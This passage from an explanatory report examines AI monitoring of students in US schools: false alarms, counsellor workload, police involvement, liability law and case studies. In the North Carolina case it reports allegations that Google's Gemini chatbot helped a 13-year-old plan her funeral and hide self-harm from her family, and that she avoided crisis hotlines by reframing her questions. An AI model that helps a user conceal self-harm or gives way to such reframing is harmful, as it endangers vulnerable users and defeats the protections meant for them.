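- apply their anti-discrimination policies to the software and train the staff responsible.

The study also recommends that policymakers fund evidence-based mental health support and set better standards for privacy, equity and oversight, according to the California School Boards Association's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*. RAND asks developers to share data so that others can evaluate their products.

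Schools would learn most from tracking outcomes. This would show whether a district's alerts mostly lead to counselling or to punishment, though not which students the system missed. Wisconsin lacked such a record for its dropout scores. The advice on opting out is harder to follow, because the researchers found that many districts require students to consent to monitoring before they can use a school device. A family that refuses has to supply its own computer, which some cannot afford. More money for support may matter more than any of the procedural advice, since RAND found that schools and their communities often lack the resources to respond to students' mental health problems even with monitoring in place.

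### One counsellor's evening

Brittani Phillips, who supports around 360 middle school students, received a "severe" alert at about seven one evening in spring 2025. Her account, which EdSurge published in March 2026, shows how much a school can leave to one person. Her district had used Alongside for three years.

Phillips first had to judge how much danger the eighth-grader was in. Alongside's procedure can supply a severity rating and the student's answers, but she still had to find out what was happening at home that night. She phoned his mother, who was in a better position to know how he was.

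That call also meant telling a parent about something the boy had typed into an app. There is a strong case for telling a parent about a suicide alert, since the parent can stay with the child and lock up medicines. But if the alert is about violence at home, the call could warn the person hurting the child. Boys have invented some of the abuse reports that reach Phillips, but she has to treat each one as possibly true until she knows otherwise.

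She also called the police. The account does not include her reason for calling. An officer can reach a house when a counsellor cannot, but a frightened 13-year-old may see the visit as punishment for being honest.

Phillips tells students that the chats are confidential until they can't be. Every counsellor who works with young people has to explain a limit like this, but it is harder to make clear in an app that students use at home to chat with a cartoon llama. A privacy expert told EdSurge that oversight by clinically trained people does not remove the privacy problems, and such chats generally lack the protections of a conversation with a licensed therapist. Students who understand the limit might type less, and those who learn of it only when the police arrive might never confide in the school again.

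The boy is alive, has moved up to ninth grade and greets Phillips in the corridor. She believes the episode built trust with the family, and it may have. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether he would have attempted suicide without the alert, or whether the police helped.

Phillips likes the product, which she says deals with the "small fires", such as breakups, and leaves her more time for students close to a crisis. She also says that the district's other monitoring tools pointed students towards discipline rather than mental health help. Sarah Caliboso-Soto, a clinical social worker at the University of Southern California, is more wary. She accepts that AI can serve as a first line of defence, but says schools should watch whether students end up with less contact with clinically trained people. Both could be right, because the time saved on breakups helps students only if the counsellor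 can spend it with them rather than on other duties.

### Caseloads and training

Phillips's caseload is not unusual. *School Counselors' Jobs Are Misunderstood. Why It Matters* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of more than 6,000 counsellors that the American School Counselor Association ran in October 2025. The association recommends one counsellor for every 250 students, but three-quarters of counsellors have more students than that, and about 11 per cent have more than 550.

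Even a fairly good system can create a lot of work for a caseload of 360 students. If the system in the earlier example screened them once, at the same 2 per cent base rate, it would flag about 41, of whom about six would be at risk. Spending an hour talking with each flagged student would take a full working week, not counting any calls to parents.

Counsellors would fit these conversations around other tasks. In the association's survey, 59 per cent named inappropriate duties among their main challenges. They most often cited coordinating disability plans and tests, covering for absent teachers, and handling discipline. Discipline duties create a particular difficulty with alerts, because a student may be less willing to talk openly about a suicidal message with someone who also disciplines students.

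The best figures on training come from teachers, who usually have less clinical preparation than counsellors. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) surveyed teachers of grades 6 to 10 for *Hidden Harms* (2022) and found that schools generally expected teachers to respond to monitoring alerts but did not train them well enough to do so.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's 2025 poll of teachers asked about training on AI in general, not on alerts. Only 14 per cent said their training had covered what to do when an AI tool seems to produce incorrect or biased results. Seventeen per cent had received guidance on checking AI systems, such as reviewing grades assigned by AI, and 11 per cent on how to respond if a student's own use of AI seems to be harming them. About seven in ten had received training on student data privacy, so schools evidently can train most of their teachers on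 a subject they consider important. The figures suggest that few teachers know what to do when an alert looks wrong, although a school could cover that in separate training on its monitoring product.

### Police contact and discipline

In 2022, teachers told CDT that schools used monitoring for discipline more often than for student safety, although parents and students supported it mainly for safety. The 2025 report still describes discipline, contact with police and the exposure of students' sexual orientation or gender identity as significant problems but finds that they have not become more common since the 2023–24 school year.

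CDT surveyed 716 teachers and 888 students who said their school monitors online activity. It asked whether a student had got into trouble "when the school's student activity monitoring saw something the student was doing online", and whether one had got into trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them. Its question about police covered both school resource officers, who are police stationed at schools, and outside officers.

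These questions cover very different incidents. Monitoring has got a student into trouble if a teacher sees a game on his screen during algebra, and also if the school suspends him over a message about self-harm. The first case is not evidence of how schools treat suicide alerts. The answers also show only whether something happened, not how often. A teacher at a school with one police visit in 500 alerts would give the same answer as a teacher at a school where police responded to every alert.

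Similarly, the 2025 poll's 39 per cent figure for out-of-hours monitoring does not show who receives an alert at midnight. In the same poll, 29 per cent of teachers at schools with monitoring said it covered students' personal devices, where alerts are likely to concern what students do at home. Students at schools that monitor personal devices were more likely to report several of the consequences, including contact with police. This may simply be because those schools monitor more of what students do or are stricter in general.

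There seems to be no nationally representative survey of counsellors, school psychologists or social workers about what they do with alerts. CDT polls teachers, students and parents, and the counsellors' association asked about the job as a whole.

In an older study, *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, high school students and staff assessed a prototype dashboard that used machine learning to monitor suicide risk from social media. They liked the prospect of more individualized help than their school's existing mix of awareness work, staff training and counselling provided. They were less enthusiastic because the dashboard had limited functions and because it raised the question of how a school should handle private messages. Better software could add functions, but handling private messages would still require, according to the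 study, agreed rules on when and how schools may use them.

### Are school psychologists equipped to question a score?

The preprint *Bias in School-Based Risk Prediction* argues that schools increasingly expect school psychologists to manage, interpret and act on the output of early warning systems and similar tools, although psychologists have had little training in detecting bias. It adds that the profession lacks representation and that the circumstances in which psychologists make decisions can strengthen their implicit biases.

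According to the preprint, bias enters these systems through their training data and persists because the software is opaque and vendors or schools do too little to check that it is fair. Feedback loops can then make the bias worse. Suppose a dropout score counts suspensions, and a boy gets a high score after a fight. Teachers who know the score watch him more closely, notice misbehaviour they would have overlooked in a classmate, and suspend him again. The new suspension raises his score the next year, which makes the first score look accurate. A school psychologist who reads the score before meeting him is also subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief.

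The preprint recommends that psychologists learn to question the authority of algorithms, identify where in the process bias is most likely to affect a decision, and look beyond the individual student to the conditions that produce risk. For the boy in the example, examining those conditions might mean asking why his school suspends so many students for fights.

This argument is theoretical, so it does not establish how many psychologists lack the training or how often bias changes their decisions. In Allegheny County, the screeners' independent information probably protected families from wrong scores, so a psychologist may protect a student better by talking to him and his teachers than by studying machine learning. Training still has some value, as Skitka's second experiment showed. Neither approach would let a psychologist discover that a system gives one group of students systematically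 higher scores, because that takes data on many students, which psychologists usually lack but the district or the vendor has.

### When the decision passes to parents

Once a counsellor has phoned home, parents decide much of what happens next. Burke and colleagues' study of MMGuardian alerts is the closest evidence on how they react, although the alerts came from an app the parents had bought themselves. The researchers surveyed parents between December 2022 and June 2023, within two weeks of an alert, and analysed the answers of the 217 who were concerned.

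About 70 per cent of parents opened the alert within five minutes. The most common responses included telling the child they loved them and talking to find out more, while punishing the child and calling 911 or going to an emergency room were among the least common. Seventy-six per cent asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The rest did not, although they were worried. The researchers suggest that some parents don't know how to ask or wrongly fear that the question will plant the idea.

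Only about a third searched the home for potentially lethal items or locked them away, which the researchers consider effective when a child is at risk. Nearly a third restricted the child's phone or other device. This may sometimes be necessary, but it can teach teenagers that they will lose their phone if they write about despair.

The parents' thoughts were less bleak than the paper's abstract suggests. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated "We'll get through this" 2.9 on average, "I am responsible" 2.5 and "This is my fault" 0.9. The abstract describes self-blame as the most strongly endorsed cognitive response, but a parent can feel responsible for keeping a child safe without feeling to blame for the child's distress.

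Sixty-two per cent said the alert had improved their relationship with their child overall, and 35 per cent said it had made no difference. About a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. Their children might have judged both effects differently.

Schools will probably get a more mixed reception from parents. The parents in the study had chosen to monitor their children, and most of the children had already received professional mental health support. More than half of the parents had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves, which may have made them more understanding or more frightened. A parent called by a school may not know that it monitors students, so the monitoring may be unwelcome news on top of the concern about their child. But unlike an app notification, a counsellor can explain how to ask about suicide, check whether there is a gun or a stock of pills in the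 house, and call again the next day.

The counsellor also has to know which adult she is dealing with. Among the parents who shared care of the child, about 18 per cent reported little or no agreement with the other adult about the risk and how to respond. If the counsellor reaches only the parent who takes the alert less seriously, she may hear that everything is under control.

### Why staff accounts cannot measure deference

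Staff are the best source on how many evenings alerts take up, whether anyone trained them and whether they trust the product, because alert logs don't contain this information. Their answers can still be biased towards memorable cases or what their employer would like to hear.

Deference is different because it depends on a comparison that staff cannot observe in their own work. One way to estimate the influence of a severity label is

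influence of the label = P(act | message with a "severe" label) − P(act | same message with no label),

where P(act | ...) is the share of staff who would take a given action, such as calling the police, in that situation. Phillips can say that she called the police after a "severe" alert. She cannot observe what she would have done that evening if the same words had reached her without the label. If she would have called anyway, the label had no influence on that decision, however much she trusts the software.

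Even a large influence would not prove automation bias unless a researcher also knew how often "severe" alerts are right.

A survey could measure how much a risk label influences staff if it included an experiment. Researchers could send several hundred counsellors the same student message, randomly mark it "low" or "severe" or leave it unmarked, and ask what they would do and whom they would call. Du and colleagues did something similar with teachers and a report on AI-written text. Counsellors might be readier to call the police in a survey than in a real case, where they may have a frightened mother on the phone in the evening.

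## Alert logs and incident reports: where the response failed

A district's alert log lists what the software flagged and, in some districts, how staff classified each alert, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. Schools rarely publish their logs, and the two best-known sets of records came out through public records requests.

### The Lawrence and Vancouver records

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised 1,200 alerts over ten months, and staff judged nearly two-thirds to be non-issues, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office*. One batch of false alarms covered more than 200 homework assignments. If the log counted each assignment separately, homework made up more than a quarter of the non-issues. Gaggle also flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them automatically, so only students who had kept copies could prove they were harmless. The district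 later adjusted the settings, and a group of students has sued the district over the monitoring.

The staff member who handles an alert decides whether it was a "non-issue". A counsellor who asks a girl about a despairing poem, hears that it was for English class and closes the alert will log a non-issue whether or not the girl told the truth. If Lawrence's staff were wrong about 5 per cent of the alerts they dismissed, they closed about 40 that deserved a response. They may also have logged some false alarms as real because they had already phoned a parent. The two-thirds figure is a good measure of how much of their work on alerts seemed pointless to staff, but it is much less reliable as a measure of how often the software was wrong.

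The school district in Vancouver, Washington, released its records partly by mistake. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked what kind of content its Gaggle software flagged, the district sent links that opened almost 3,500 unredacted student documents without a password. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, report that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Many alerts were serious, but many others were false alarms, such as an essay about consent and a silly chat between friends. These alerts reached the school even though Gaggle's reviewers look at a screenshot first. One sophomore had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

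Between October 2023 and October 2024, nearly 2,200 Vancouver students had at least one alert, about 10 per cent of the district's enrolment. At the sophomore's school, which specialises in the arts, about one in four students had one. Students there probably write more stories and poems, which alone could explain much of the difference, though they may also be more troubled.

Vancouver's staff see some value in false alarms. One counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a student she may not have met before. A log that only marks alerts as "issue" or "non-issue" doesn't record that benefit. But not every student wants that meeting, and at least six students in the released documents may have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender identity. The district pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one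 extra counsellor, who would also meet students that staff hadn't met before.

Alert logs don't record the students the software missed. A Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a student who learned about Gaggle stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Both reactions reduce the number of alerts without making any student safer. To find the missed students, a district would have to start with those who came to harm or asked for help some other way, then check the log for their names.

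A large number of alerts does not show that a district responds well to trouble. Owasso's schools received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment. A nonbinary student there died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Bryan and Lurye do not say whether any alert concerned this student. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, which the families had made in person or in writing.

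### Two arrests

The best-known case of a wrong response to a flag is the arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in August 2023. Most people heard of it through an Associated Press story two years later, in August 2025.

The girl was chatting with friends through her school account when they teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged that line. The teasing was a few lines above it. Someone at the school or the district must have received the alert, but the public accounts do not identify that person or describe what they checked. Police arrested her before the school day was over. According to her family's lawsuit, the authorities interrogated and strip-searched her and held her overnight, and her parents could not see her until the next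 day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

Her mother says the remark was wrong and stupid but clearly not a threat, and she blames software that flags words without regard to context. Gaggle's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in blaming the school, says it should have treated the remark as a teachable moment. Under Gaggle's usual procedure, one of its own reviewers would also have seen the remark and thought it worth forwarding.

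This was a commission error if her mother's description of the conversation is accurate, but it is less clear that it was automation bias. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. The software brought the remark to an adult's attention, but the principal may have acted because of the law, and might have done the same if a classmate had shown them the line on a phone. Better alerts would not have helped children whose jokes reached the school in other ways. WPLN News' *threats of mass violence* reports that the law had led to felony charges against children over jokes and misunderstandings, and that legislators passed a fix in April 2026.

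In DeLand, Florida, a 13-year-old boy used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. According to The Western Journal's *Florida Boy, 13, Arrested from School After Police Say He Asked ChatGPT*, which relies on local television and People magazine, Gaggle sent the alert straight to a deputy stationed on the campus, who arrested him. The boy said he had been "just trolling" a friend who annoyed him. That may be true, but any adult who read the question would have had to find him and ask. A counsellor would then have had several options. The coverage does not say whether anyone who knew the boy had a part in the decision to arrest him.

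Some software also captures text that a student has deleted. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and quickly erased it, and staff removed them from class within minutes. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Family sues Marana school district over never-sent email* describes how an Arizona district suspended a sophomore over a message that he deleted within seconds and never sent. A deletion could mean that the student thought better of a joke or wanted to hide a plan, and staff cannot tell which from the alert alone.

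### The North Carolina case

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl, called Emma Doe in the complaint, sued Google over events that included a serious failure in her school's alert system. The following account is based on the complaint, the family's lawyers and press coverage of both, and no court has tested any of it.

Emma's school had blocked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini chatbot app on her school-issued laptop, but she could still reach Gemini through AI Mode, a chat feature in Google Search. At first she asked about schoolwork. In December 2025 she began writing about personal worries. According to the complaint, as reported in HeadTopics' *Lawsuit*, she sent more than 600 messages in December, nearly 900 in January and about 3,200 in February. By the end of January she was asking about suicide. On 13 February she started a Google document titled "Funeral",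 which she returned to over the next month. Her parents allege that Gemini convinced her she had major psychological disorders, helped her plan the funeral and coached her on hiding her self-harm from her family.

The school's monitoring software flagged the document on 17 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). That was 32 days after the student had started it and more than three months after the chats had turned personal. The chats themselves apparently produced no alert. It is not publicly known whether the software could read conversations in AI Mode. If it could not, the school had blocked two chatbots but left a third open without being able to see what students typed into it.

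The alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, according to a press release on EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the case page of one of the family's law firms. The lawyers say that the school had "misconfigured" another company's software and that the former counsellor alerted the parents. El Observador's *Una adolescente en EEUU usó la computadora escolar para planear su suicidio*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says that the alert eventually reached current staff and that the school messaged the mother at about 7:30 p.m. to say her daughter was in imminent danger. Both accounts can be true if the former counsellor also contacted the school.

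A second, more important discrepancy concerns the timing of the first alert. El Observador attributes a delay of weeks partly to the first notification going to the former counsellor's phone. But if the software raised its first alert on 17 March and the mother acted that evening, the wrong phone number delayed the family by hours at most, and the weeks were lost because the software did not flag a document called "Funeral". If there was an earlier alert, it sat for weeks with someone who no longer worked at the school. The vendor's log would show which of these happened, but it is not public.

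Emma's mother, who was out at an arts event, logged into her daughter's school account and watched her type a suicide note. Emma's father, who was at home, intervened, and the parents took Emma for an emergency psychiatric evaluation.

The parents sued Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet, but not the school, the district, the former counsellor or the company that supplied the monitoring software. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment, infliction of emotional distress and a breach of California's law on companion chatbots. Because the people responsible for the alert system are not defendants, they have not had to answer the claim about the contact list, and the case may end without anyone establishing how a former employee stayed on it.

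Google says it is reviewing the claims and takes them seriously. Its spokesperson said the company had worked with medical experts, shows hotline information when someone may be in crisis, and has the same protections in its AI search features. The parents say Google's products never sent an alert to anyone. According to The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts*, a Bloomberg report, the parents also acknowledge in their complaint that Emma often told AI Mode not to show hotlines or links, or presented her questions as research for a school project. Google says it designed its systems to resist such attempts.

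The parents say Google does not give student accounts a full history of their AI conversations, so they can read what Emma typed but not most of the chatbot's replies. They have a few passages that she copied into documents, and they infer the rest from her next questions. Google presumably has the missing replies and may disclose them during the case.

The family filed the suit on 2 November in Santa Clara County Superior Court. NDTV's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Chatbot's Role In Teen's Suicide Planning* reports that Google moved it to federal court two days later. The lawyers announced the suit that same day, which some coverage gives as the filing date. Google said that week that it would turn Gemini off by default for school accounts, but schools that want Google Search will have to accept its built-in AI features, the route Emma used. Coverage up to 21 November mentions no ruling.

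### Which failures are deference

These incidents went wrong at different points, and only some of them involve a person giving way to a machine.

| Failure | Where it appears | Deference or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept a wrong flag | The Tennessee arrest, on the mother's account | Deference, if the flag outweighed context that staff had or could easily get |
| Nobody reads a right flag | Perhaps North Carolina, if there was an earlier alert | Organisation |
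| The software raises no flag | Emma's chats, and her document for 32 days | Software and settings, but deference if staff take silence as reassurance |
| The alert goes to the wrong person | The former counsellor in North Carolina | Organisation |
| The school hands the response to police | DeLand | Organisation, since someone chose the recipient in advance |

In the North Carolina case, the system alerted a former counsellor who was still on the contact list. This was not deference, which requires someone who receives the system's output and could have judged differently. Staff who distrusted every alert would have had the same contact list, so training on automation bias would not have fixed the problem. Sending a test alert to every contact at the start of term probably would have, and it would take an afternoon.

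An unread alert is the hardest failure to document, because it is discovered only if a student later comes to harm and somebody goes back to look. The number of alerts makes this failure likely. The New Franklin district in Missouri has about 400 students, and Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, according to The Pitch. Even 200,000 would be 500 per student. Staff there give higher priority to students with repeated alerts. This is sensible and fits the pattern Sumner and colleagues found in Bark's data, but it puts a student whose first alert is the serious one at the bottom of the list.

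Police involvement can also make it harder to judge how good the flags were. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These took place under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a psychiatric evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. The district has more than 100,000 students, roughly five times as many as Vancouver, so 500 alerts is a remarkably low count. It may include only the alerts that reached the district's safety officers.

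WUSF does not report what the doctors concluded in the 72 cases, so the hospitalisations show that the authorities acted on the alerts, not that the software was right. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The threshold for starting one should therefore be high.

### Reported rescues

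Successful interventions should be examined as closely as failures. Tracy Clements, then director of counselling in Neosho, Missouri, had been sceptical of the monitoring software her district was trying out. Within weeks it alerted her that a student had searched for the fatal dose of a medicine. When she could not reach the parents by phone, she drove to the house and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. The district then arranged help for the student.

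This account is strong because the alert reached someone trained to act on it, she checked it in person, and what she found did not come from the software. It is far more persuasive than GoGuardian's count of students protected from harm. Nobody can know whether the student would have taken the pills, and the story rests on Clements's word, though she has no evident reason to invent it. She gives the software only part of the credit for the district's results, and also points to years of earlier work teaching students how to cope and where to find help.

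In another reported success, from the Highline district near Seattle, a student used the monitoring to ask for help. A former superintendent told Bryan and Lurye that the middle schooler, who was possibly being trafficked, used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that one of them would read the words. A trusted teacher or a text line might have worked as well, but this student evidently chose the monitored account.

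The North Carolina case can be counted as both a failure and a rescue. The family's lawyers describe months in which no adult knew what was happening. The monitoring company could say that its alert led a mother to her daughter's suicide note while the girl was still writing it. That is a rescue by the standard applied to Neosho, although the alert came late and reached the family through someone who had left the school.

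Neither list can be used to calculate a rate. Failures become public when a family sues, a reporter requests records or police announce an arrest, so the known ones are mostly dramatic and involve parents willing to speak. Rescues become public through vendors promoting their products and staff who are glad they acted. Privacy hides the ordinary cases of both kinds, such as a boy who got help after a quiet conversation or a girl who stopped confiding in anyone after a pointless one. The Lawrence and Vancouver records are less selective because they include alerts too minor to make the news, but they contain little about what happened to the students afterwards.

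A district could do better by drawing 100 alerts at random from its own log, including those that staff dismissed. For each alert, someone who wasn't involved in the original response could find out what the student wrote, who received the alert and when, what that person checked before acting, and how the student was doing a few months later.

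## Court cases: who is liable for acting or failing to act

An American school can be sued for ignoring an alert or for acting on one. After a suicide, families mostly claim negligence under state law, while students whom a school has monitored or punished mostly claim that it violated the US Constitution. Negligence law and the rules on suing public bodies vary by state, so a ruling in Ohio does not bind a court in Oklahoma. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a school is liable for ignoring an alert from monitoring software. The closest rulings concern a warning from a student's girlfriend and a web filter that failed to block harmful videos.

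### What a family has to prove

If a counsellor closes an alert about a ninth-grader's message without talking to him, and he dies by suicide a week later, his parents must prove each of four things to win a negligence claim. First, the school owed him a *duty* of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent this kind of harm. Second, its staff *breached* that duty by doing less than a reasonable person in their position would have done. Third, the breach *caused* his death. Fourth, the family suffered *damage* that the law compensates, which nobody disputes after a death.

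Breach depends on what the counsellor knew when she closed the alert. In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. The action threshold for risk scores rests on much the same comparison. A phone call home is a small burden, so a jury could find it unreasonable to skip the call even if only one alert in seven is right. The jury would probably hear nothing about the six families whom such calls alarm for no reason.

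Causation is often harder to prove. In most civil cases, the parents must show that their son would more likely than not have lived if the counsellor had acted. If a talk with the counsellor would have prevented one such death in three, he would probably have died anyway, so the claim fails even though the talk was clearly worth having. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which nobody else is responsible.

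### How a school comes to owe a duty

*AI Goes to School* (Krent, Etchingham and colleagues, 2019) traces the grounds on which courts have held that schools must protect their students. The oldest is custody. A school takes the parents' place while it has the child, and its duty usually ends when the child leaves. In Stephenson v. City of New York (2012), an eighth-grader attacked another eighth-grader two blocks from school before classes began. The school had suspended both students over a fight two days earlier, but New York's highest court held that it had no duty to prevent the attack. By the same reasoning, a school would have no duty to protect a student who types a suicidal message at home at night.

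Other courts have found that a school's special relationship with its students creates a duty that can extend beyond school grounds. The leading case on suicide is Eisel v. Board of Education, which Maryland's highest court decided in 1991. Friends of Nicole Eisel, who was 13, had told a school counsellor that she intended to kill herself. When counsellors asked Nicole about it, she denied it, and they told neither her parents nor the school's administrators. She died away from school, in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl.

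The court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they have notice of a student's suicidal intent. The judges reasoned that because the harm is so great, even a fairly remote possibility of suicide may be enough to create the duty. They allowed Nicole's father to take his claim to trial, without finding the counsellors liable.

An alert can give a counsellor the same kind of notice that Nicole's friends gave, and it leaves a record of when the counsellor received it. The Maryland judges did not think that a denial alone ended the counsellors' responsibility, so a counsellor may still be responsible after a student says an alert was a mistake, even though the student may be telling the truth.

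A school can also take on a duty by offering protection that people come to rely on. In Florence v. Goldberg (1978), a New York mother had stopped walking her child across a dangerous junction because the police had posted a guard there. One day the guard was ill, the police told nobody, and a car hit the child. The court allowed the mother's claim because she had relied on the guard.

A family rarely has a valid claim under the federal Constitution when a school fails to act. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state's failure to protect someone from private violence generally does not violate the Constitution unless the state has that person in custody or has increased the danger. Federal appeals courts have held that a school's limited custody of its students does not meet the custody exception.

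Armijo v. Wagon Mound Public Schools (1998) concerned whether school officials had increased the danger to a suicidal student. They suspended him and sent him home without notifying his parents, although school policy required notice and they apparently knew that he had access to guns at home. The appeals court held that a claim could go ahead if the evidence showed that the school had made his suicide more likely. A principal who responds to an alert about self-harm by sending the student home alone may therefore face a stronger constitutional claim than one who never opens the alert.

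### When immunity ends the case

Even a family that can prove negligence may lose because of governmental immunity, the state rules that protect public bodies, and often their staff, from many damages claims. Governments once had almost complete protection. Congress gave up part of the federal government's immunity in 1946, and Oklahoma passed a law on claims against local public bodies in 1978, according to the Oklahoma Bar Association's *The Punitive Paradox*. These laws allow some claims and exclude others. In *Cain v. Ponca City Independent School District I-71 et al* (Justia), a federal court described Oklahoma's current act as the only way to recover damages from a public body in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence.

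Many states give employees immunity for discretionary acts, which call for judgment, but not for ministerial acts, which must be carried out as prescribed. An assistant principal who considers whether a violent poem warrants a phone call is using discretion. If district policy requires him to forward every "Imminent" alert to the crisis team and he forgets, he has failed to perform a ministerial act. Some states also withdraw immunity for wilful or reckless conduct.

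The wording of a school's own policy can therefore greatly affect a claim of immunity. Good Morning America reported on a lawsuit over the death of a girl, Maddison Ocheltree, whose school allegedly had a policy that officials who learned of suicidal intentions "shall then notify" the parents as soon as possible. According to the suit, a teacher had shown two officials a text message about Maddison's intentions. "Shall" leaves less to judgment than "may", so it gives a family a better argument against immunity. In the proposed BPS101 procedure for Lightspeed alerts, the end-of-day deadline for reviewing a "High" alert looks ministerial, while the principal's decision that the alert is harmless in context looks discretionary.

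When school staff breach a clear duty, the family does not always have a right to sue or recover damages. Krent and colleagues cite courts in Illinois and New Hampshire that refused to hold schools liable under anti-bullying laws. The heading of Oklahoma's law on suicide awareness in schools, printed in Justia's *2021 Oklahoma Statutes* (2021), lists a duty to notify parents along with immunity from civil liability and limits on lawsuits.

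### Krent's argument that software turns judgment into duty

Krent and colleagues argue that following monitoring software protects a school district from liability, while failing to follow it puts the district at risk. They think schools that adopt current technology and follow its procedures should escape liability, as doctors generally do when they keep to the accepted standards of their profession. They even think courts should dismiss a claim that staff should have noticed something a student typed if the software scanned it and raised no alert.

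But staff who ignore an alert may lose their immunity, according to Krent and colleagues. Without the software, staff have to decide whether a remark is serious enough to warn anyone about, and courts usually defer to that judgment. They argue that a district that installs the software relies on the program for that judgment instead, so once an alert calls for a warning, passing it on becomes a ministerial act, meaning one that involves no discretion. The duty would also cover what students write at home, because the software scans that too.

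They support this with cases about the federal government, which keeps its immunity for choices based on social, economic or political policy but can be liable for failures caused by inattention. For example, nobody can sue an agency for deciding on policy grounds to put up a guardrail instead of a warning sign, but someone might be able to sue if the agency knew about the danger and forgot to act.

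Advertising the system creates another risk. Parents who hear that software watches their children around the clock may watch less closely themselves, as the mother in the Florence case did. They might then have a claim even if the software raised no alert. Krent and colleagues advise districts to describe the software as just a tool and to tell parents and students to stay vigilant.

They also advise staff to record their reasons briefly when they disagree with an alert, and to tell parents in any close case. In their view, telling parents about a suicide alert should free the school from liability, since parents have the main responsibility for getting treatment. The advice to tell parents needs an exception for a student who writes about violence at home.

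The researchers expect that a district could eventually be negligent for not having the software if it proves as good as advertised. They compare it with smoke alarms, which were once rare and expensive. An Ohio court later let a jury consider the lack of one as evidence of negligence. They acknowledge that for now, paradoxically, a district without the software learns about fewer dangers and is less likely to be liable for them.

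### How well the argument fits the evidence

A district that defends itself by saying it followed the software needs the software to work well. Krent and colleagues call the companies' claims of effectiveness credible, but the figures they cite come from the companies themselves. Gaggle claimed to have stopped 447 deaths by suicide in about eight months, and Bark claimed to have prevented 16 plausible school shootings in a year. Krent and colleagues also conclude that it is too early to tell how well the products work. The products still appear to lack independent validation, so there is no accepted standard of accuracy that a district could meet by buying one.

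This matters most for students whom the software misses. The system in the earlier example fails to flag one at-risk student in five. A court that dismissed every claim about an unflagged message would protect even a district that had never asked its vendor about the miss rate. A judge could just as well find it unreasonable to rely on a product that nobody had tested. The comparison with smoke alarms has the same weakness, since engineers can test an alarm by filling a room with smoke.

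Low accuracy also weakens the argument that an alert creates a ministerial duty. Krent and colleagues quote a Kentucky court's definition of a ministerial act as one "arising from fixed and designated facts". If an alert is right one time in seven, it is an estimate, and deciding whether the student meant what he wrote still takes judgment. Their advice to record reasons also suggests that staff have discretion, because a recorded reason helps only a counsellor who was allowed to disagree with the alert.

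Their argument is stronger for the steps before that judgment, such as keeping the contact list up to date, opening the alert and meeting any deadline. In the North Carolina complaint, an alert went to a counsellor who had left the school, which looks like inattention rather than a policy choice. A counsellor who reads an alert, talks to the student and closes the alert with a note is in a much better legal position than a school where nobody reads it, even if the student comes to harm in both cases.

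### An essay that never reached the parents

Nate Silagyi was a 15-year-old freshman at Edmond North High School in Oklahoma. In August 2019, he wrote an essay called "Running out of Reasons" for his English class. In it, he described having had suicidal thoughts and said he would probably have to talk to the principal. He died by suicide on 21 November. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, reports that his mother found the essay on his phone weeks later.

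His teacher, Kendall Allen, said in an affidavit that before she read the essay, Nate had emailed her to say he was probably "overreacting". A few days after reading it, she asked him about the struggles he had described, then let him sit with his friends, and he seemed happier in class. In October, she told his parents that she was worried about him and he seemed troubled. His mother says Allen never mentioned suicide, and Allen's affidavit does not refer to that part of the essay. The school's attorney said Allen had fulfilled her duty to report at the October meeting.

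The district told The Frontier that it monitored students' school devices with software that scanned their Google Drive and email for comments about self-harm. It is unclear whether the software flagged the essay, and the district declined to discuss the case. If the school received an alert, the family could argue that staff ignored it. If the software missed the essay, Krent's reasoning would protect the district from a claim about the missing alert, but not from one based on what the teacher had read herself.

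Nate's parents sued for negligence, according to KJRH's *Student's school essay expressed thoughts of suicide*. The defendants listed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma's *Silagyi v. Independent School District No. 12* (2023) include the district, its board, Allen, the software companies Gaggle and iboss, and Craig Robison LPC ("LPC" usually stands for licensed professional counsellor).

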